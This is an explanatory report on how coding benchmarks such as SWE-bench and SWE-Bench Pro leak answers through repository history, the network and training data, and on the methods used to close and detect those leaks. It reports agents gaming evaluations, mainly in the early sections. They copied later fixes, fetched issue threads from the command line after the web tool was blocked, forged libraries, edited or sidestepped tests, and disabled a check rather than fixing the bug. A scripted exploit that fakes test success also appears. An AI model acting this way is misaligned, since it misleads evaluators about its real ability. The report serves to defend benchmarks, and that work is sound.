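The obvious way to stop leaks from the history is to delete every commit after the base commit. Badertdinov and the SWE-rebench team did this after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, copied a fix from a later commit. They kept the earlier commits, which can help an agent understand the project, just as they help programmers learn why a line of code is there. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about Epoch's own runs of the benchmark, describes a similar rule that removes all history after the original issue.

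Jain and the Center for AI Safety go further by replacing the repository's whole history with a single new commit before the agent starts, and restoring the original only for grading. This is easier to check because nobody has to decide which commits are safe, but the agent also loses the legitimate clues in the history.

Neither method helps if the image contains another copy of the answer. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe a SWE-Bench Pro task where this happened. An early repair removed the fix from the history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere. The earlier agent's steps no longer worked when the researchers repeated them, so the leak appeared closed. But when they ran agents on the task afresh, an agent read the leftover copy in one of seven attempts.

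Luo and colleagues therefore test a repair by repeating the known exploit, then running new attempts and examining how any of them passed. The new attempts show whether agents can find another route and whether the task is still solvable without one. A builder needs a fair number of attempts to be confident. If one attempt in seven finds a leftover copy, eight attempts will all miss it about 29% of the time, and it takes 20 to have a 95% chance that at least one finds it.

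A repair also has to change something that the harness uses. In one Ansible task, a configuration field named the commit that contained the fix, but the harness never ran that field. Editing it would have looked like a repair but had no effect.

### Limiting the network by phase

An agent with open network access can look up the fix, so SWE-Bench Pro V2 lets it reach only the model while it works, although setup and grading can still use the internet. This restriction protects against leakage only if it covers every tool. Some scaffolds offer a web search that runs outside the container, on a machine the restriction doesn't cover, so Dan and colleagues switch those tools off too. Badertdinov's team found that restricting the web tool alone was not enough. After the team removed the later history, Claude Code read the original issue and pull request through its web tool. When the team restricted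 that tool, the agent fetched the same discussion from the command line.

Some evaluators block particular sites. The Center for AI Safety blocks five GitHub addresses, and SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate September 2026 repair of SWE-Bench Pro, also uses a list of forbidden domains. Such a list misses any site its author did not think of. In a task about modelling an industrial robot, Luo and colleagues found that three models had reached the same reference description through different repositories. The researchers could not realistically block every address, so they cut off all outside access. They then ran three new attempts per model, and only one attempt passed in total, this time legitimately.

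Allowing only approved sites is safer. Jain's harness blocks all access except to package registries, the servers from which installers download libraries. Agents can then install what they need, but a registry may also have a newer release of the project that contains the fix. CAISI found OpenAI's o3 installing newer versions of libraries and reading their source code. A proxy that hides releases newer than the base commit, like the one RepoLaunch uses to build environments, would largely prevent this.

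Strict limits also cut agents off from legitimate information. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) notes that some issues contain links or images that an agent without web access cannot open. Its evaluation still bans web retrieval, on the grounds that the risk of leakage matters more. The ban is reasonable for old public bugs, and a builder could restore most of the missing information by saving the linked material in the task.

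### Grading the patch in a clean container

An agent can also interfere with the grading. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran the verifier in the same container the agent had worked in. Dan and colleagues showed the danger with a scripted agent that edited no source code. It replaced the program that runs the tests with one that always reported success and got full marks.

V2 instead saves the agent's changes as a patch and grades it in a fresh container, where anything the agent changed outside the patch is gone. In some runs, agents that could not download a library built an imitation of it outside their patch. Gemini did so in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also forged a library version. All of these attempts passed in the agent's own container and failed in the clean one.

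An imitation inside the patch is still there when the patch is moved to a clean container, so Dan and colleagues also check patches for warning signs, such as a large new folder that resembles an outside library. Clean-container grading doesn't protect against looked-up answers, because a copied fix works in any container.

### Restoring the test files

Agents sometimes edit the tests, but SWE-bench's grading software restores the original test files before running them, so the edits have no effect. CAISI found that several models tried this on SWE-bench Verified without success, most often o4-mini, with eight instances. The V2 verifier also restores the data files that tests read and removes any new test files that would clash with the hidden ones.

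Restoring the tests does not stop an agent from writing code that satisfies only those tests. In the same set of runs, o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that would not work as real fixes. In one, the bug caused an internal check to fail, and the model disabled the check instead of correcting the data. Preventing these false acceptances takes better tests.

Epoch AI also tells the model not to modify the tests, mainly to be fair to it. A model might sensibly rename a function and update the tests to match. Its patch would then fail because the restored original tests would call the function by its old name.

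### Reviewing transcripts

Evaluators read transcripts to find leaks that their other measures missed. There are usually too many to read by hand, so a language model does most of the reading. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the reviewing model received a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to leave out, and a general category for anything else. People then checked every successful case the model reported.

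A plain text search of the transcript takes less work but is less precise. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better*, the evaluators could not disable history commands in every agent, so they marked a passing run as failed if its transcript contained either of two such commands. This rule would fail an agent that had read only old commits and miss one that reached a later commit another way.

Luo and colleagues use a more careful procedure, which they applied to 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. A script first flags suspicious events, such as access to outside sites. A language model then reads the run and decides whether the agent earned the pass. A second model argues against that decision, and if the two disagree, a third decides. An unearned pass may be due only to weak tests, so it does not by itself count as a violation. A violation requires evidence that the agent knowingly chose to use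 a specific way around the task, and that this affected the grade or was meant to.

Its accuracy is uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves and agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25, because most runs belonged in the same category. The language models matched the researchers on all 31 runs where both researchers chose the same exact label. Those were presumably the easier cases, so the match is weak evidence of the models' accuracy on borderline ones.

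A model that has memorized the fix does not need to look for it, so its transcript may look like honest work.

### How much scores fall

Jain ran the same models in an ordinary harness and in a strict one that hid the history and restricted the network.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary | Strict | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
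| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The strict harness lowers some models' scores more than others, enough to change their ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 in the ordinary harness but lost to it in the strict one. Leakage may not explain every lost point, since the strict harness also blocks some legitimate uses of the network.

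Counting copied solutions overstates how much copying inflates a score. Jain reviewed transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its SWE-Bench Pro passes, or about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Yet the score fell by only 14 points in the strict harness. If all the lost passes were ones with a retrieved fix, the model could still pass about three quarters of the tasks on which it had copied. The corresponding share in Dan and colleagues' experiment was 68% (237 of 351).

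Comparing results task by task helps separate leakage from chance. Dan and colleagues report that when the SWE-Bench Pro Verified team blocked leakage, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Random variation between two runs would produce about as many changes in each direction, so it can explain only a small part of the 186. Leaks from the commit history alone have a smaller effect. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) estimate that later commits in the public SWE-Bench Pro images inflate the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%.

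These effects can change quickly from one model to the next. The table shows Luo and colleagues' results for SWE-Bench Pro. It counts a task if any of the model's passing attempts on it involved a violation.

| Model | Passed tasks examined | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
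| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The choice of tasks explains a small part of the fall in violations for Fable 5.1, because a model that stops copying may fail a task, which is then not counted. Even on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four. A more serious problem is that the runs did not all have the same access to the network and the history. The newest models may be less inclined to look for the answer, or they may have had fewer chances to find it.

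An audit of older models is a poor guide to the next ones. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a 2025 CAISI article, Hamin and Edelman reported that at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs succeeded through leakage. An evaluator who left the network open because of that figure would have been badly misled a year later.

### Whether looking up the answer is cheating

Suppose an agent is told only to fix a bug, has open network access, and finds and applies the published fix. Hamin and Edelman would call this cheating, even though the agent broke no rule. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. CAISI adds that the situation is unrealistic, since a programmer fixing the bug at the time could not have copied a fix that didn't exist yet.

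But the agent did what its user asked, and no one told it to avoid the internet. A programmer who ignored a published fix and spent a day writing another would be wasting time. Jain accepts that open access can be legitimate when a task is meant to test how well agents use everything around a real project. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) also treats some contact with the answer as honest, including when the model remembers a fix or comes across later commits during routine browsing.

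The disagreement is mostly about blame, and an evaluator can score the run without resolving it. If the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can work out a fix, a pass earned with a copied fix should not count, whatever the agent knew or intended, because copying is not evidence of that ability. Calling the model dishonest is a stronger claim and needs evidence that the model knew the lookup was off limits, most plainly a rule against it in the instruction.

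Hamin and Edelman recommend stating such rules, and Gui cites audits in which naming the forbidden sources reduced attempts to use them. A rule alone is weak protection, though, because scores then depend partly on how well each model follows it. Dan and colleagues replaced SWE-Bench Pro's instruction not to edit tests with a verifier that undoes the edits. Evaluators can similarly enforce a ban on lookups by closing the network, while still stating the rule so that the test is fair.

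### Patched and unpatched images

Two evaluators can report scores on the same benchmark even though their agents had different chances to find the answer. The SWE-bench team removed later history from its images, but Jain's team had downloaded the images before that fix. The Center for AI Safety repaired its own SWE-Bench Pro images and warned that the official ones in a public registry might still be unrepaired.

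Poolside, a company that trains coding models, reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four of the agent benchmarks it used were open to leakage through the repository history or the web. It removed the later history from the affected images, ran its own models on the patched versions, and found no significant cheating when it reviewed the transcripts. It compared these results mostly with scores that competing developers had published for their own models, which may not have been run on the patched versions.

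| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Laguna M.1 | 49.2% | Poolside, patched images |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 50.9% | Developer's published figure |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 52.6% | Developer's published figure |

Laguna M.1 trails by 1.7 and 3.4 points. If the other developers ran their models on images that still contained the fixes, leaks could account for either gap, since Jain found that closing leaks lowered scores by up to 20.7 points. But those developers may have used clean images, or their models may never have looked for the fixes. Poolside also corrected the names of some graded tests in SWE-Bench Pro, which can turn a failure into a pass and so favours its own models. Readers therefore can't tell from the table which of the three models is best.

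Poolside had a reason for using published figures, since agent scores depend heavily on the scaffold and settings, and a company that runs its competitors' models in its own setup may put them at a disadvantage. It could have avoided both that problem and a comparison between scores from different images by also running Laguna on the unpatched images. Readers would then have had one score to compare with the published figures and another, from the patched images, to trust as a measure of ability.

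## Training-data contamination and how it is detected

Contamination happens during training, so closing off the test environment does not prevent it. A task can be partly contaminated because its material is public in several places.

| Material in the training data | What a model could learn | In the Django username task |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Where things are and what they are called; later versions also contain the fix | The corrected pattern in today's source code |
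| Issue discussion | The cause of the bug, and sometimes a solution | Grosse's suggested pattern |
| Reference patch | The exact change | `$` becomes `\Z` on two lines |
| Tests | Names, messages and behaviour that the grade depends on | Usernames ending in a newline must fail |
| Benchmark file | All of the above, under the task's identifier | django__django-11099 next to its patch and tests |

A model that knows Django well, as its maintainers do, may write better patches for it, and that familiarity is not a fault in itself. But if the training data included a copy of Django newer than the fix, it is harder to tell whether the model used its knowledge of the project or recalled the answer.

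### Exposure, recall and a higher score

Exposure means that a task's material was in the training data. Recall means that the model can reproduce some of it. A higher score means that the model passes tasks it would otherwise have failed. A model may not recall material it was exposed to, and recalling it may not raise the score, although people often treat evidence of one as evidence of the next.

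A model can be trained on a text without memorizing it. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* that a benchmark file may be one training sample among billions.

Exposure to a benchmark can also leave a model's score unchanged. Anthropic searched its training data for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs. It describes the search in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model. Anthropic then altered 100 items so that the right answer changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memorised answers probably did little to raise their scores.

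A model that recalls the solution to a task might have solved the task without it. In one SWE-bench task, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, and only at the end switched to helper functions identical to those in the reference patch.

### Searching the training text

The most direct evidence of exposure is a copy of the task in the training data. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024), Riddell, Ni and Cohan searched two public collections of training text, The Pile and The Stack, for HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They found 12.2% of HumanEval's tasks in The Pile and 18.9% in The Stack, according to *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024).

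They also compared scores on the tasks most and least similar to the training text, and found a gap of 32–62.5%, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Some of that gap may not come from memorization, because a problem that appears all over the internet is likely to be a standard exercise, and standard exercises are easier. Studies also disagree on whether contamination changes how models rank. Riddell and colleagues found that removing the contaminated tasks did not change the ranking, but *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* found different rankings on contaminated and uncontaminated benchmarks.

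For SWE-bench, Ramos and colleagues checked only whether The Stack contained the repositories. Depending on the version, it contained 83% to 92% of the repositories in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. This establishes exposure to the projects but not to any particular fix, which a project's developers may have written after The Stack was collected. Most leading model developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it.

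If a model reports how probable it finds each piece of text, researchers can look for signs of exposure without the data. For a text of $n$ tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the average negative log-likelihood is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) .$$

A low negative log-likelihood (NLL) means that the model assigned a high probability to each token, given the ones before it. Ramos and colleagues measured NLL for the corrected files in several bug benchmarks and for files from new repositories. The older model codegen-multi had an NLL of 0.15 on Defects4J, a set of Java bugs first released in 2014, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 86%. On new Java repositories, its NLL was 5.63 times as high, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 43%. The model could also continue one Defects4J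 solution word for word, including the comments.

Llama 3.1, a newer model with far more training data, showed much smaller differences between benchmarks. This is weak evidence that it memorized less, because the measure requires an exact match. In one case, the model put a line break inside an expected sequence of tokens, and the measure counted the sequence as wrong although the code was the same. Models can also predict sequences correctly without having memorized them, because ordinary code is predictable. On average, the models correctly predicted 47–48% of five-token sequences even in the new repositories. Likelihoods are generally unavailable for closed models, which include most of those at the top of the leaderboards.

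### Asking for what the prompt leaves out

Closed models can still answer questions. A recall probe withholds information that a model should need, and checks whether the model supplies it anyway.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to name a file that the reference patch changes, given the issue and the name of its repository but no code or list of files. OpenAI's o3 named such a file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

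This is less surprising than it sounds, because about a quarter of the issues mention the right path, and anyone who knows a project well can often guess which file is involved. The researchers therefore repeated the test on other tasks and separately counted issues that contain no file paths or import statements. The table averages the ten models' results, as read from the paper's charts.

| Tasks | All issues | Issues without paths or imports |
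|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 57% |
| Newer tasks, same repositories | 50% | 39% |
| Tasks from seven other popular Python projects | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember specific tasks and are also biased towards the 12 SWE-bench repositories. The charts are weak evidence for the bias, since on newer tasks the models did no better in those repositories than in other popular projects. (The paper's text gives somewhat different ranges from its charts for the last two rows.) The large drop is between old and new tasks in the same repositories. Memory of the old tasks would explain it, but so would outdated knowledge of the project, if developers have since moved or added files.

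A harder version of the test gives better evidence. The researchers deleted the functions that the reference patch changes and asked models to recreate them from the issue, the rest of the file and the functions' names. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also occurred in the developers' corrected code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer tasks from the same repositories and 13.9% on tasks from other projects.

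Most of a corrected function usually existed before the fix, so a model could produce this overlap after seeing only an old copy of the repository. Liang and colleagues therefore subtracted each answer's overlap with the buggy version from its overlap with the corrected one. The Claude models' answers were closer to the corrected code on Verified, while most models' answers were closer to the buggy code on the newer tasks. This suggests that the models had seen the old tasks' fixes, either in the patches themselves or in later versions of the projects.

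In the researchers' last test, the models saw only the code just before each changed section. The lowest-scoring model, o3-mini, reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 11.7% of the Verified tasks, and the highest-scoring, Claude 4 Opus, did so in 31.6%. The researchers didn't run this test on newer tasks, so it is unclear how many matches were short, obvious lines that a good programmer would also have written.

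### OpenAI's probe of three models

OpenAI ran a more aggressive probe for its February 2026 analysis. For every task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. After each turn, it could change its approach by rewriting the instructions, rephrasing the question, or supplying the opening words of the other model's reply, such as "Let me be precise about the wording."

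After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed by hand the strong examples the company published, one for each model. These examples prove different things.

GPT-5.2 was asked about django__django-11451, a request to skip a database query when the username is missing. The question included the identifier and most of the title. The model answered with the condition `if username is None or password is None`, which matches the developers' reference patch, including a password check that the question hadn't mentioned. OpenAI says that the model output the exact patch, but the model put the condition in a different place. The reference patch applies the condition after looking for a username passed under another name,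 such as `email`. The model's version applies it before that step, so it would reject such a login.

When asked about a patch to the astronomy library Astropy that stopped an automatic conversion of data, Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method. It also quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it, which are the lines the patch deletes. Those lines were in the public repository before the patch, and the question had already revealed that the patch removed the conversion, so a model that had only seen the old code could have given the same answer.

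The third example is django__django-11099, the username task. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier and the benchmark's name, yet it described the bug in its own words and reproduced the whole patch, including the line numbers. It also kept the `^` at the start of the pattern, as Django's developers did. A model working from the issue might well have copied Grosse's `\A` instead. A model could learn the corrected pattern from Django's current code, but not that the pattern belongs to number 11099. Gemini 3 Flash had therefore almost certainly been trained on the pull request, the benchmark file or a copy of one of them.

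OpenAI concludes that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. The evidence is good enough for this modest claim, mostly because of the Gemini example. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced strong evidence, so its three examples could be drawn from a handful of such tasks or from hundreds. When it ran the probe on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete patch. Patches in SWE-Bench Pro are longer, though, which makes them harder to reproduce from memory.

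*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models leak knowledge of the tasks in Verified. Human experts split each issue into pieces and revealed them one at a time, from broad to specific, starting with the identifier and a few general pieces. After every round, they checked whether the model had produced anything about the task that wasn't yet in the prompt. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. This figure includes naming the right file or function, which general knowledge of the project can explain. Recall of the patch's code or test details is harder to explain that way, and occurred on more than 18% of the tasks.

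### Tasks that only memory should solve

OpenAI first suspected contamination for a different reason. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

One of them was django__django-14725, whose tests use a parameter called `edit_only`. The instruction doesn't explicitly ask for it, and a programmer adding the feature could have picked any name. In its reasoning, the model noted that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, which list the parameter under version 4.1. The model could therefore have learned the name from later Django documentation without seeing the reference patch or the benchmark file.

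Memory is most valuable on tasks like this. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a model passes task $i$ without remembering anything specific to it, and $q_i$ the chance if it does remember. Let $h_i$ be 1 for tasks that it remembers and 0 for the rest. The inflation of its score over $M$ tasks is then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h_i\,(q_i - p_i) .$$

On the username task, $p_i$ is probably close to 1 for any current model because the issue suggests a pattern that works, so remembering the patch adds almost nothing. On the pylint task, which depends on the unstated name `get_annotation`, $p_i$ is close to 0, and remembering that name could bring $q_i$ close to 1. As models improve, $p_i$ rises on the fair tasks and stays low on the unfair ones, so a growing share of the benefit of memory comes from tasks with faulty tests. A leading model's last few points on such a benchmark may therefore reflect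 its training data more than its programming ability.

If all 31 passes came from memory, memory added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. The true figure for these tasks is probably lower, because some of the names may be guessable from the project's conventions. OpenAI says a model might guess `get_annotation` by intuition. Memory could also have added points on other tasks, if the model remembered them and would otherwise have failed.

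A tester can also create the same situation by withholding something a task requires. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on it with no tools and no time to think, and the model still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of the longer answers contained real deduction from general knowledge, so Anthropic also counted only short answers, of which 15.1% were right, and considers that figure the better upper bound on memorisation. The coding equivalent would be to grade patches that a model wrote without seeing the repository, but a failure would do little to rule out memorisation, since a model could remember the idea of a fix and still need the code to apply it.

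### Changing what a familiar project looks like

Recall probes show what a model remembers when somebody asks. Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much familiarity matters when an agent is actually working, by disguising the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes four kinds of change:

1. It rewrites the instruction in different words.
2. It renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, for example. The renaming is a translation layer between the agent and the real repository, so the agent's commands still run on the original code.
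3. It changes the order of functions and classes within a file.
4. It rewrites the code around the bug in a different style without changing what it does.

The researchers kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed, which showed that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken. They created three differently disguised versions of each task and averaged the results.

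| Model | Original | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | not reported | 42.3% |

The Gemini model's 14.4-point drop isn't typical, because the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage.

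Rewording the instruction left two models' scores unchanged and lowered DeepSeek's by two points, so these models were not simply recognising the text of an issue and reproducing the matching patch. Renaming caused most of the drop in performance. More than 80% of the extra actions agents took in the disguised repositories were for navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent that normally found the faulty file at once by searching for a familiar method name had to work through the directories instead. It submitted the same patch, but after 217 actions instead of 37.

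Liang and colleagues showed that models could name files in repositories they couldn't see, and suggested that the scores partly reflected memorised tasks. Chen and colleagues' results, however, suggest that remembering the project's layout and vocabulary helps most, and that agents can replace much of this memory by searching. All the models kept roughly three quarters or more of their original score.

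The drop could also occur because the disguise makes the code harder to understand. A reader can guess from the name `QuerySet`, but not from `LedgerSuite`, that the class has something to do with database queries. Even a human programmer new to Django would be slower with the second name. To test this explanation, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release. It passed 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, which they take as evidence that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder.

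That control is too small to be conclusive, and it covers only one model. The model passed 19 of the 110 tasks. On Verified, the disguise reduced its passes by about a quarter. The same proportional drop here would be four or five tasks, which is about as much as scores can move by chance. The agents were also limited to 250 actions per task. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 actions to 100, so some of its runs may have failed because they ran out of actions.

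How much the drop matters also depends on what the score is used for. The original score is the relevant one for someone who wants help with Django, because they benefit fully from the model's familiarity with it. A company with private code doesn't get this benefit and should expect performance closer to the lower score.

### Whether recall shows that scores are inflated

The argument from recall to inflated scores has four steps:

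1. The model supplies details of a task that weren't in the prompt.
2. It can know those details only because it saw that task's material in training.
3. It uses this knowledge when it works on the task.
4. Without the knowledge, it would have failed some of the tasks that it passes.

Leading questions can make the first step unreliable. GPT-5 could see the reference patch while it wrote its questions, and a hint can greatly narrow down the answer, as the question about the missing username did. OpenAI used a second judge to catch such hints. But GPT-5 also had 15 tries at each task, and the strongest evidence of contamination comes from the best of them, so an occasional lucky guess will look like memory. The Gemini example is convincing largely because its prompt contained no hint.

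The main objection to the second step is that a model may be familiar with the projects in general. They are some of the most widely used Python projects in the world, and a model that knows their source code will get many file names, function names and even whole lines right without having seen the issue or its fix. The Astropy example fails for this reason. Liang and colleagues partly address the objection by making a comparison with newer tasks from the same repositories, and they address it better by making one with the buggy code.

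The third step holds at least sometimes, since GPT-5.2 mentioned the `edit_only` parameter while solving the task. But it doesn't always matter, because Mythos Preview already had a tested solution when it switched to the developers' helper functions.

Recall probes cannot complete the fourth step. In the formula for inflation, they estimate $h_i$, whether the model remembers a task, but not $p_i$. Finding $p_i$ would require a comparison model that is identical except that its training data never included the task, and none of these studies had one. A developer could train such a pair on a small scale, but doing so for a leading model would mean paying for the training run twice. Researchers instead approximate the comparison with disguised tasks, private tasks, or tasks created after the model's training cutoff.

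Recall shows that a benchmark is no longer a clean test, and the near-impossible tasks make it very likely that some scores are too high. But this evidence gives almost no indication of how much too high they are. If a model can recite 18% of the patches in Verified, memorization might account for 18 points of its score or for only one point.

### Keeping tasks out of the training data

OpenAI recommends that anyone who publishes a benchmark put a canary string, a distinctive piece of marker text, in every file, so that developers can search their training data for it and remove any file that contains it. It also recommends putting the files behind a password so that web scrapers can't read them.

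OpenAI offers no evidence that canary strings or passwords work. A canary string works only if every developer chooses to filter for it, and it is lost when someone copies a task into a blog post without it. A password stops automatic collection but not a person who opens the files and posts them elsewhere. More importantly for SWE-bench, neither protects the original sources, such as Django's repository, issue tracker and release notes, which carry no marker and need no password. These precautions make more sense for tasks written from scratch.

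Developers can also search their training data for the tasks themselves and remove them. This presumably reduces exposure, but Anthropic does it and still saw signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro. Its image filter worked well on CharXiv, but most of the questions and answers remained in the data as text. Some BrowseComp answers had spread online in forms that Anthropic could not easily identify.

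Developers can try to detect contamination that they couldn't keep out of the training data. For its memorisation screen, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every submitted patch with the reference patch and estimate the probability that the model being tested had memorised the reference. Signs of memorisation included identical code where other approaches were possible and matching distinctive comments. Anthropic told the Claude model to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for long stretches of identical comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the tested models, Anthropic dropped the task for all of them.

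At Anthropic's standard setting, this removed 8–15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview had led Claude Opus 4.6 by between 9.5 and 24.4 points on the three benchmarks, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. That seems right about the lead, and a similar improvement on private benchmarks supports it. But both models may have seen the answers, which can make both scores too high without changing the lead.

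The screen also misses memorisation that leaves no trace in the patch. The fix for the username bug is so small that a model would submit much the same patch whether or not it had memorised the fix. `edit_only` would also be hard to catch if the rest of the patch were original.

Outsiders also cannot check the results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems and that the model's lead over its predecessor held when those problems were excluded. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* criticizes Anthropic for still reporting the full score of 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro without saying which problems it had flagged. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) puts an asterisk next to the same benchmark, and Ganhotra quotes the footnote: "labs have noted evidence of memorization." Ganhotra wants developers to publish their leakage checks and a second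 score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. Anthropic already computes such a score for its screen, so publishing it with the list of flagged tasks would take little extra work and would let other developers score their own models on the same subset.

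## Collecting new tasks by date

A model cannot have trained on a task created after its training cutoff. Benchmark builders can therefore use a time split, which sorts tasks by creation date so that evaluators can test each model only on tasks newer than its cutoff. A fixed set of tasks soon becomes older than the newest models' cutoffs, so some builders run a continuously updated benchmark, which gains new tasks on a schedule.

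A builder can update a benchmark by adding tasks or by replacing them. Suppose a benchmark starts with 500 tasks and gains 50 a month. After a year it has 1,100, and a new model may have been trained on nearly all of them, so its overall score is weak evidence of how it handles new tasks. If the builder replaces all the tasks with 50 new ones every month, every task is fresh, but models tested in different months have no tasks in common. As a compromise, the builder can keep every task, record its date, and score models on tasks from a chosen period, or window.

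### Dated contest problems

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced date windows to coding benchmarks in 2024. An evaluator compares models on problems published between a start and an end date, with the start date set after the models' training cutoffs. If a developer hasn't published a model's cutoff, the evaluator uses the model's release date. The problems come from three programming contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Contest problems suit this method because each has a public date, and thousands of contestants have already tested whether the wording is clear. A script collects the problems and drops those that include images or accept several correct answers.

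The LiveCodeBench paper covers 612 problems from May 2023 to August 2024. The public collection later grew to 1,055, but as of July 2026 its newest problems dated from April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's reference article *LiveCodeBench*. Any model trained since then may have been trained on all of them, so for new models LiveCodeBench is now an ordinary fixed benchmark. It has also become too easy. In September 2026, the *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed a top score of 90.52% for Claude Fable 5.1, with the next two models within about a point. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with continuously updated problems from Codeforces and two olympiad-style competitions.

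### SWE-rebench from pull request to leaderboard

SWE-rebench applies the same idea to bug fixes in real repositories. The 2025 paper by Badertdinov and others gives the number of candidates left after each stage.

| Stage | Left |
|---|---|
| Pull requests linked to issues | about 450,000 |
| Passed the screening rules | about 153,400 |
| Installed, with the right test results | 21,336 |
| Chosen for the benchmark | 294 |

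The team gathers pull requests mainly from GitHub Archive, a public daily log of GitHub activity. For the paper, it took more than 30,000 Python projects with permissive licences. The screening rules resemble SWE-bench's, but they also require a pull request to resolve only one issue and change no more than 15 files.

Language models then handle installation automatically. The paper's method produced a working setup for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The team next runs each pull request's tests with and without the developers' fix, as SWE-bench does. A task needs at least one test that fails without the fix and passes with it, and no test may fail once the fix is applied.

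Most of the 21,336 remaining tasks are meant for training models. For the benchmark, the team selected only tasks with issues from 2025 that were 16 to 1,000 words long. Each task also needed a fix of at most three files and 500 words, at most 50 fail-to-pass tests, and a low or moderate difficulty rating. These limits keep the tasks manageable but exclude large changes, which make up much of the hard work in programming.

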